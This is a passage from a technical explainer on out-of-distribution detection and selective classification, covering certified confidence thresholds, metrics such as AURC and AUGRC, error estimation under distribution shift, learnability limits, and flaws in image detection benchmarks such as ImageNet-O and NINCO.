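Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later criticised AURC itself for giving too much weight to a few very confident errors (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). In the table, the error at 0.96 accounts for 14.3 of the 18.7 points, and it would have added 29.3 if it had ranked first instead of third. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones, before averaging. With AUGRC, the same change in rank raises the error's contribution only from 8 to 10 points.

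Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the most confident "errors" were on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels, so AURC was partly penalising methods for mistakes in the dataset. AUGRC therefore seems the better summary for research. Traub and colleagues accept that someone running a system at one fixed threshold still needs the selective risk at that threshold.

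### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold may work on a small sample by chance. In the table, accepting seven predictions let through one error, a rate of 14%. But even if the true error rate were 52%, a sample of seven would contain at most one error about 5% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for luck. The developer chooses a target error rate r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, then supplies m new labelled examples. The procedure has four steps:

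1. Sort the examples by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n examples that this threshold accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which a sample of n would contain k errors or fewer with a probability of only δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉.
4. If b is below r*, loosen the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise tighten it. Repeat from step 2, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

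Step 3 solves this equation for b:

C(n, 0)(1 − b)ⁿ + C(n, 1) b(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k) bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. With no errors, the left side is (1 − b)ⁿ. For instance, if a single threshold accepts 100 examples without an error and the right side is 0.05, b is 3.0%. The search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, and any of them could produce a misleading result, so the procedure divides δ among them.

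On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and used about 25,000 labelled images to choose the threshold. With a guaranteed error of at most 2%, the network ResNet-50 could answer 59% of the test images, and its actual error was 1.9%. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. When only the best guess counted, the network could answer 26% of the images with the same 2% limit and 65% with a 10% limit.

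The guarantee requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, and it applies only to the average over accepted inputs, not to each one. When Jaeger and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-100 with a 15% target, the threshold worked on ordinary test images but let through too many errors on corrupted ones. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) found a similar problem with a threshold for accepting the early steps of a model's reasoning. A threshold calibrated for a 5% risk on arithmetic had a 14.8% risk on a set of school maths problems, though one calibrated on the school problems had a 5.1% risk on arithmetic. Guarantees that allow for such a shift need further assumptions.

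The guarantee can also require a lot of labelled data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many accepted examples a developer needs for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, a single certificate requires 179 examples, while separate certificates for fifty groups, such as groups of patients, require 450 examples per group. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups requires 13,407, because it is hard to distinguish 9% from 10%.

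*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores at several thresholds and sample sizes in a small experiment with one CIFAR-10 network. The guarantee had to hold for all 315 combinations at once, so each was allowed a failure probability of only 0.05/315. At that level, certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 171 accepted examples, even if none is wrong. With 250 labelled images, no threshold could be certified for a score based on feature distances. With 1,000, entropy accepted 85% of test images with an observed error of 2.1%. This is well below the 5% target, so a less cautious threshold could have accepted more images and still met it.

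### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Most refusals can be mistakes when unfamiliar inputs are rare, though the threshold affects how many are. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector refuses 95% of them but also 30% of the familiar ones. Only 950 of its 30,650 refusals, or 3.1%, are of unfamiliar inputs.

The operator could instead cap false refusals at 5%, or 4,950 familiar inputs. Even if the detector still caught every unfamiliar input, these would make up only 17% of refusals. More realistically, it would also catch fewer. The table supposes that detector A then catches 60%, and compares it with a detector B that has the same AUROC. (Both have 89.1% if their curves run in straight lines between the points given.)

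| Detector | Familiar inputs refused | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Total refusals | Share of refusals that are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 950 | 30,650 | 3.1% |
| B | 30% | 887 | 30,587 | 2.9% |
| A | 5% | 600 | 5,550 | 10.8% |
| B | 5% | 800 | 5,750 | 13.9% |

Detector B is clearly better under the 5% cap, and detector A is better at 30%. AUROC does not show this difference because it averages over every false refusal rate, including rates above 50% that few operators would accept.

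For detector A, the cap avoids 24,750 needless refusals but lets through 350 more unfamiliar inputs, or about one for every 71 refusals avoided. The cap is worthwhile if accepting one unfamiliar input does less harm than 71 needless refusals. This is the same comparison of harms as in Chow's rule, but it does not require a probability for each input.

### Setting a threshold without examples of the threat

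A developer can measure how many familiar inputs a threshold refuses, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will catch if nobody knows what they will look like. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how much this matters. They tested four monitors on each of six image classifiers. Each monitor faced nine threats, which were new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. The aim was to refuse wrong predictions and accept right ones, as in Guérin and colleagues' work. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of labelled images:

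- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the threat;
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats;
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

Choosing the threshold with examples of the actual threat worked best. Without such examples, it was best to use familiar images alone and treat the network's ordinary mistakes on them as the cases the monitor should refuse. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not help and often made results worse. Dang and colleagues suggest that such a varied mixture spreads out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, so the best threshold for the mixture suits no particular threat. Their statistical tests compared ranks, so they show which approach tends to do better but not by how much.

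What the tuning tries to maximise also matters. Dang and colleagues started with F1, a common measure that combines precision (the share of refusals that are justified) with recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold refused every input. If 80% of the tuning examples are errors, refusing everything has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 89%. They then tried balancing the numbers of right and wrong predictions before computing F1. They also tried the g-mean:

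g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of right predictions accepted)

The g-mean is zero for a monitor that refuses everything, and it was the better choice when only familiar images were available.

The next table shows one monitor, based on the Mahalanobis distance, facing one adversarial attack. Its AUROC was 84.8% in every row.

| Threshold tuned on | Measure maximised | Errors caught | Right predictions refused |
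|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | F1, balanced | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Familiar images | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar images and this attack | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar images and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

Dang and colleagues chose this case because the thresholds differed so much. They add that familiar images worked unusually well here, probably because the attacked images look very much like the originals.

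If developers can name a threat in advance, software can tune a monitor to detect it. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that can, for example, tune a monitor to catch as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. But the best monitor depends on the threat. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm was the best of 19 at detecting added noise, with an AUROC of 89%. On digits with inverted colours, its AUROC was 0%, meaning it ranked practically all of them as more familiar than normal digits. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tunes a detector's other settings using only the network's training data. This worked better than simpler approaches for detectors with many settings, and about as well for those with few.

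A threshold can fail even on new data from the same source. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, split a set of sound recordings in half and used one half to tune a monitor for a cough detector. The tuned threshold had an F1 of 82% on that half but only 34% on the other, even though the AUROC there was still 0.86. The monitor measured how far a sound was from the typical cough in the tuning half, so the coughs in that half probably seemed closer to typical than new ones would. Gogulapati avoided this problem by using separate images to compute the class averages and to set the threshold.

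### What a bad threshold looks like in use

A threshold that is too strict creates too much work for the people who handle refusals. With detector A at a 30% false refusal rate, a reviewer has to look at about 32 cases to find one unfamiliar input, and may start approving refusals without looking. If the staff have time to check only 5,000 refusals, chosen at random, they would see about 155 unfamiliar inputs. Under the 5% cap they would see about 540, even though the detector catches fewer in total.

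A loose threshold causes failures that are harder to notice. Under the cap, detector A accepts 400 unfamiliar inputs along with 94,050 familiar ones. The 400 don't appear among the refusals, so the operator also has to check some accepted answers. A random sample of 1,000 accepted answers would contain about four of the unfamiliar inputs, and a sample of 100 would probably contain none.

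## What can be guaranteed about unfamiliar inputs

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) presents statistical assurances about how often a model will fail in new conditions as a goal. The guarantee from a certified threshold holds only for inputs like the labelled examples, so extending it to new conditions requires an assumption about what has changed. Checking a random sample of accepted answers reveals errors only after the system has made them.

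### Importance weighting

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a scan classifier will do on new patients whose scans nobody has labelled. One route in the 2016 paper is importance weighting, which reuses old labelled scans but counts each one according to how common its kind is among the new patients:

w(x) = p*(x) / p0(x)

Here p0 is the training distribution and p* is the distribution in use. To estimate the new error rate, the hospital adds up the weights of the labelled scans that the classifier gets wrong and divides the total by the number of labelled scans.

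For example, scans from portable machines might make up 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the scans the classifier sees in use. Each portable scan then gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and every other scan gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of portable scans and 5% of the rest, its error rate is 5.25% in the training distribution and 17.5% in use.

Only about ten of the hospital's 1,000 labelled scans come from portable machines, and each error on one of those adds five percentage points to the estimate. Three errors would give the correct 17.5%, but two would give 12.5% and four 22.5%. If the labelled data contained no portable scans, there would be nothing to weight, and the hospital would have no estimate for half its scans. For the same reason, importance weighting can't predict how a cat-dog classifier will handle airplanes.

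The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that a given scan has the same probability of each diagnosis in both places (p0(y | x) = p*(y | x)). "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this assumption very strong. It also can't be tested without labels from the new patients, so the estimate can be wrong without any sign of a problem.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that uses a model to predict which users will cancel. In one scenario, users really do become less active. In another, a fault in combining database tables records zero activity for a random half of users, so recorded activity falls in both cases. The table shows how far each method's estimate of the model's F1 was from the true value.

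| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting works well when users' behaviour changes. When data go missing, it does worse than assuming no change, because it treats active users whose recorded activity is zero like truly inactive ones, who are more likely to cancel. Optimal transport assumes that the records changed but the users did not, and it fails when behaviour changes. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the data pipeline for faults and reproducing any they find in old labelled data. This generally improved the estimates, but it relies on information that the users' recorded activity does not contain.

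### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The streaming example is a case of a general result. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and of the unlabelled new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs. That also requires assumptions that fix the probability of each label for each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

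A simple medical test shows the problem. Among 1,000 patients, 200 are sick, and 180 of those cough. Of the 800 healthy patients, 80 cough. A classifier that labels every cougher "sick" makes 100 errors, a rate of 10%. Later, half of the patients cough, and nobody knows which of them are sick. There are at least two possible explanations:

- An outbreak has raised the share of sick patients to 50%, while sick and healthy people cough as often as before. The error rate is still 10%.
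- The clinic has started inviting more people with coughs, and a cougher is as likely to be sick as before. The error rate is now 16.7%.

Label shift and covariate shift can produce exactly the same unlabelled data. When they do, a method that is right about one must be wrong about the other.

Label shift is at least partly testable. If 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people cough, label shift can't explain a clinic where 95% of patients cough, because no mixture of the two groups would produce that rate. The 2016 paper prefers assumptions like this because they can be partly tested. Another option is to collect some information about labels in the new conditions. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) adapts a classifier using a small amount of weakly labelled new data, which removes the need to assume a particular type of shift.

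### Estimating errors from agreement

Unsupervised risk estimation predicts a model's error rate from unlabelled data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes it as promising because it might work even when the new data look completely different from the training data.

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, divide each input into three parts, called views. They assume that the views are independent once the correct label is known. Each view then provides separate evidence about the label, and how often the views agree reveals how accurate they are.

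The simplest case has three cat-dog classifiers, one for each view, which are each as accurate on cats as on dogs. Two classifiers with accuracies a_1 and a_2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a_1·a_2 + (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)

If c_1 = 2a_1 − 1 and c_2 = 2a_2 − 1, this becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = c_1·c_2

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of unlabelled photographs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c_1·c_2 = 0.48, c_1·c_3 = 0.32 and c_2·c_3 = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c_1² = 0.64, so c_1 = 0.8 and classifier 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3.

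But c_1 could also be −0.8. Classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree just as often, so the method has to assume that the model is right more often than not. Steinhardt and Liang make the same point with a classifier of the digits 0 and 1, since nobody could tell from unlabelled images whether the two digits had swapped meanings.

Their full method handles many classes and estimates the average cross-entropy loss instead of just the share of errors. It applies to a model that adds up class scores from the three views and then takes a softmax. The steps are:

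1. Run the model on the unlabelled inputs and record the scores f_v(x, i) that each view v gives to each class i.
2. Average these scores, their products for each pair of views, and their products across all three views.
3. Find the class shares π_j and the average scores M_v(i, j) that would produce those averages. M_v(i, j) is the average score that view v gives to class i when the correct class is j.
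4. Match the recovered classes to the model's labels in the way that gives the lowest loss.
5. Calculate the estimated loss:

loss = average of A(x) − sum over classes j of π_j · (M_1(j, j) + M_2(j, j) + M_3(j, j))

A(x), the logarithm of the softmax denominator, can be computed without labels. Step 3 relies on the views being independent within each class, so that the average product of two views' scores equals the product of their averages. The amount of data needed does not depend on the number of pixels, but in practice it grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes. Rare classes and classes that are hard to distinguish from the views require more data.

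Steinhardt and Liang tested this on handwritten digits. They built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so the views were independent. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and then dimmed the test images by varying amounts. With 10,000 unlabelled test images, the estimates were accurate across the range of dimming.

Ordinary images would be a harder test of the method. For example, three sets of pixels from one handwritten 4 share its slant and style, so they tend to mislead a classifier together. If all three views always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every input, and the simple calculation above would put their accuracy at 100%. Steinhardt and Liang show that the method can allow for different ways of writing a 4 if the views are independent within each of those ways, but they call the three-view assumption the most restrictive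 part of their framework. The method also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, and a picture of an airplane given to a digit classifier would violate that assumption.

### Later estimates and an "almost" provable bound

Later methods dropped the three views and relied more on experiments. Garg and colleagues use labelled familiar data to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of those inputs, the threshold is set so that 10% of them fall below it. If 27% of the new inputs fall below the same threshold, the predicted error rate on them is 27%.

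On ImageNet, these predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points for natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, and 4.9 points for artificially damaged images. A simpler estimate, the average top probability, was off by 6.0 and 8.5 points. The method did much worse when known classes contained new subtypes, such as unseen breeds in a class of dogs. Its average error on four such tests was between 7 and 18 points, still lower than the simpler estimate's 22 to 30.

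More recent work has similar limits. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates the error rates of radar detectors as conditions change. Most estimates from its better method were within 0.1 of the true rate. This is useful for noticing a collapse in performance, but a detector with an estimated error rate of 5% could have a true rate of nearly 15%.

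An average can also hide dangerous cases. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier methods usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. They therefore tried to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If even the critic can't disagree much, the model is probably accurate. The limit is

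error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data) + sampling margin

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones, a difference of 28 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and a 1% chance that sampling error makes the limit wrong, the margin is 3.4 points. The model's error rate on the new inputs is then at most 5 + 28 + 3.4 = 36.4%.

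This limit is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the gap in the model's disagreement with the correct labels is no larger than the gap in its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the limit holding. The assumption held in nearly all of their image experiments, including some where accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. This is good evidence that it holds for similar shifts, but it could still fail under a new kind of shift.

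The critic also has to be strong enough, because a weak one makes the limit too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the loss used to train the critic can favour the wrong one, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Their replacement loss does not have this flaw, and using it gave a larger gap in disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

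### Learning what to refuse from familiar data alone

These methods estimate an error rate for a whole set of inputs, whereas a detector has to decide on each input as it arrives. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector can learn this from familiar examples alone. The test data are a mixture:

D = (1 − π) · D_in + π · D_out

Familiar inputs come from a distribution D_in and unfamiliar ones from D_out. The training data give no information about D_out or about π, the share of inputs that come from it. The full problem includes labelling the familiar inputs correctly, but the difficulty already arises in deciding which inputs to accept. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the best possible error rate for every pair of distributions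 under consideration.

No algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can be guaranteed to find the best detector if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose inputs are single numbers, familiar ones are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of all test inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, the detector should accept everything from 0 to 1. If they lie between 0.4 and 0.6, accepting that range would let through every unfamiliar input, an error rate of 50%. Rejecting it would wrongly exclude only a fifth of the familiar inputs, or 10% of all inputs. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them whether to accept 0.5.

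The best decision also depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs. If that share were 1% in the second world, accepting everything would cause errors on 1% of inputs and refusing the middle range would cause errors on 19.8%, so the best decision would reverse, again with no change in the training data. Switching to AUROC, which does not depend on the share, does not solve the problem, because Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for it.

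Ruling out overlap does not always make detection learnable. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, has about 10^7,398 possible versions, too many for any training set to cover a meaningful share.

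### Why a gap helps

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can fail even when the supports, the regions where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can occur, are completely separate. This problem is not specific to neural networks, since it remains when the detector can use any rule and collect as many examples as a particular case requires.

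The familiar region may contain tiny holes. For example, familiar inputs might fill the range from 0 to 1 except for a small interval around 0.437, where all the unfamiliar ones lie. A finite sample leaves spaces between its points, and any of them could contain such a hole. If the detector rejects inputs in these spaces, it will reject many familiar ones, but if it accepts them, it could let through every unfamiliar one.

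If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). When α is 10%, that limit is 9%. Accepting every input would give an error rate of 10%, so in the worst case even the best algorithm is only slightly better than having no detector.

A known minimum gap changes this. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. Suppose the training examples are 0.10, 0.35 and 0.80, and τ is 0.20:

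| Training example | Range that it makes safe |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

The detector accepts inputs from −0.10 to 0.55 and from 0.60 to 1.00, and refuses all others until more data arrive. An input of 0.57 may be familiar, but it is too far from any training example to be sure. A new training example at 0.50 would make inputs from 0.30 to 0.70 safe to accept, closing the gap between the two ranges.

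If the assumption is true, this procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input, even with three examples. More data only reduces the number of familiar inputs it refuses, which eventually approaches zero. Because the familiar region can be very spread out, no fixed amount of data is enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a fixed amount is enough if the region also has a known maximum width R.

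Their proof divides the region into M small cubes, each narrow enough that one example makes the whole cube safe. It then calculates how many examples will probably reach every cube that matters. For inputs with n dimensions, this gives

M < (2√n · R / τ)ⁿ and N = (M / ε) · ln(M / δ)

With N examples, the detector wrongly refuses at most a fraction ε of familiar inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. (The paper's formula has M/ε inside the logarithm, but its derivation gives M/δ.) The table uses a width of 1, a gap of 0.20, and 5% for both ε and δ.

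| Dimensions | Limit on the number of cubes | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,060 |
| 2 | 200 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 5,200 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 10^15 | 7.5 × 10^17 |

These are worst-case figures. Real images probably occupy a small part of the space, so fewer examples may be enough. Still, the bound gives no practical assurance for Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector, which compares 512 features without a known gap.

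Garov and Chaudhuri also consider supports that are separate but have no fixed gap between them. Detection is still possible if the density of one kind of input changes no faster than a known rate. That density must fall to zero before the other kind's region starts, so few inputs of the first kind can lie close to that region.

Another possible assumption is that every point on the straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar. In one dimension, the detector could then accept everything from 0.10 to 0.80. This assumption is not enough in two or more dimensions, because nearly all familiar inputs might lie on the edge of a circle, and straight lines joining a finite number of those points would miss almost all of the edge. The assumption works if the familiar inputs also have a density, which prevents them from concentrating on the edge, but again no fixed amount of data is always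 enough.

### Checking the assumptions

Someone who relies on one of these guarantees has to believe its assumptions about the new conditions. Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false, but rarely that it is true.

| Method | What has to be true | What unlabelled data can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Labels depend on inputs as before, and training covered every kind of input | Whether some kinds of input are missing, but not whether the labels changed |
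| Three views | The views are independent within each class, and the model is not systematically reversed | Some violations of independence, if there are more than three views |
| Critic | The correct labels do not widen the disagreement more than the critic does | Indirect signs of how reliable the limit is |
| Minimum gap | Every unfamiliar input is more than τ from every familiar one | Nothing conclusive without knowing which inputs are unfamiliar |

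A fourth view helps test the assumption that the views are independent, because four classifiers have six pairwise agreement rates but, in the simple case, only four unknown accuracies. Some combinations of rates would therefore contradict the assumption. Engineers can also check independence on labelled familiar data, but fog could later make all the views fail together.

The gap is especially hard to verify. In the example, if the true gap is 0.05 instead of 0.20, an unfamiliar input could lie at 0.20, and the detector would accept it because it is only 0.10 from a training example. An engineer could measure the distances to some unfamiliar inputs, but the next one might be closer. The distance measure also has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues' network gave dogs almost the same features as cats, which left no useful gap between them, even though the animals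 look different to people.

Labelling some of the new inputs avoids most of these assumptions. If a hospital has doctors check 200 randomly chosen scans from its new patients and they find that the classifier got 20 wrong, its error rate on those patients is probably between 7% and 15%. The hospital doesn't have to assume anything about how the new patients differ from the old ones, but it has to repeat the check when its patients or machines change.

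## Testing detection on benchmarks

Doctors can label 200 scans to learn how well one classifier works at one hospital, but researchers comparing detectors need a test that everyone can run. They can't include every unfamiliar input, so they pick a few collections of images or text to stand in for the rest. Most later improvements to these tests fixed problems with the choice of collections.

### The first tests

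Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for these benchmarks in 2016. To study silent failure, they trained a classifier on one public dataset and tested it on examples from that dataset and from another, which supplied the unfamiliar inputs. They used AUROC to measure how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated the two groups. The table shows some of their results.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average top probability on unfamiliar inputs |
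|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 75% | 65% |
| Newswire grammar | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire grammar | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The classifier in the last two rows is a tagger, trained on the Wall Street Journal, that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Its confidence on weblogs was close to the maximum, and MSP hardly separated them from newswire. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the weblogs are unusually close in style to the training text. But it isn't clear that the tagger should decline to label them. The same parts of speech appear in weblogs, so it may well label the words correctly, and the AUROC doesn't depend on whether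 it does.

The product reviews raise the same problem, because they are positive or negative just as film reviews are. The five extra newsgroup topics, however, are new classes, so the classifier has no correct answer for them. The 2016 tests therefore mixed covariate shift with semantic shift. They also included familiar inputs that had been realistically distorted to make them unfamiliar. These are closer to the noisy speech that Amodei and colleagues proposed, but most later detection benchmarks kept only the borrowed datasets.

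### Calibration as an alternative test

The 2016 speech experiment required calibrated confidence, which AUROC does not measure. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested calibration on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They tested classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks on inputs that were gradually less like the training data. For example, they added noise, blur and other damage to images at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Adjusting the softmax temperature on familiar data gave good calibration on familiar images, but not on more heavily damaged ones. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and a handful of networks gave most of the benefit.

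Calibration tests match the second part of the 2016 aim, a model that detects when it is performing badly, better than detection tests do, but they are awkward to apply to new classes. A cat-dog classifier is wrong about every airplane, so its calibrated confidence would be zero, but the higher of its two softmax probabilities can't be below 50%. This probably helped keep the two kinds of test separate, with calibration used for damaged inputs and AUROC for new classes.

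### Larger images and road scenes

When Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit, they moved from CIFAR-10 to full-size photographs with hundreds of classes, where MSP's weakness became clear. They also questioned whether a detector should score whole images. A street photograph may be ordinary except for one object on the road, and a self-driving car has to locate that object.

Earlier driving tests also had faults. Researchers made Fishyscapes by pasting foreign objects into street photographs, often with the wrong lighting or orientation, so a detector could find an object by recognizing that it had been pasted in. Lost and Found let developers train on many of the objects that appeared in the test.

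For their StreetHazards dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues used a driving simulator instead. They placed 250 three-dimensional models, including kangaroos, bathtubs and helicopters, in simulated streets, and the simulator rendered the light and shadows. For BDD-Anomaly, a test on real photographs, they removed every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from a driving dataset before training, and then tested on 810 images that contained them.

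The detector gives each pixel a score. On BDD-Anomaly, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 87.7% for MSP. FPR95, the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalous pixels, fell from 24.5% to 14.0%. Even at the lower rate, only roughly 5% of the flagged pixels would belong to an anomaly, because anomalies fill just 0.83% of an average image. Many of the rest lie along the outlines of ordinary objects, where the network has low confidence about whether a pixel belongs to, say, a car or the road behind it.

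### Familiar objects in unfamiliar images

To test detection on ImageNet, researchers usually took images from other collections and assumed that they showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this assumption in *In or Out?* by looking through 400 random images from each common test set.

| Test set | Images that show an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
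| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels. For example, Places has a hayfield category, and ImageNet has a hay class. In other cases, the picture happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a photograph of a striped texture.

These images penalise good models. One shows a flying fox hanging in front of oranges. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, recognised the oranges with enough confidence that the detector accepted the image. This counted as a failure to detect an unfamiliar input. An older network, ResNet-50, misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

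Contamination can lower scores substantially. If a detector perfectly separated unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, and ranked the contaminated Places images like any other familiar images, its AUROC would be about 70%, because the 40.5% of images that are really unfamiliar would all rank correctly and the other 59.5% would rank correctly half the time. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, both detectors they tried improved substantially, and the differences between them grew.

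Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, using a network's five best guesses to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and left out any doubtful cases. For instance, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet labels its orangutan class with both the general word "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species. On the cleaned images, many of the eleven detection methods they tested had trouble consistently beating MSP. Many detectors that did well on photographs also failed on simple synthetic images, like those a broken camera might produce.

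### Difficulty that depends on the model

Another fault of ImageNet-O was that its scores reflected how much a model differed from ResNet-50 as well as how good it was. To make the benchmark hard, its makers chose images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 525 classifiers on it, and ResNet-50 did worst.

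Galil and colleagues instead build a separate test for each model. They measure the model's average confidence on each unfamiliar class, sort the classes by it, and form groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty, from easiest to hardest for that model. They use separate images of each class for sorting and for testing. A developer can then look at the level that matters for the job, which might be only the middle level for an entertainment app but the hardest for a medical system.

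Detection got worse for every model as difficulty rose, and was close to chance at the hardest level. Some of these cases are hard for people too. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is an ImageNet class, and every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. But contamination probably explains part of the result. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 38% of the images they sampled from this benchmark, and choosing the classes on which a model is most confident tends to select such images. Models are also harder to compare when the test is built separately for each one, because no two are tested on the same images.

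### New classes without a new look

A detector can also score well by responding to incidental differences between the images instead of to the new classes. If the familiar photographs come from one website and the unfamiliar ones from another, they may differ in framing, sharpness or background. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove these differences, known as covariate shift. They took their unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 ImageNet classes come, because the two share a collection method.

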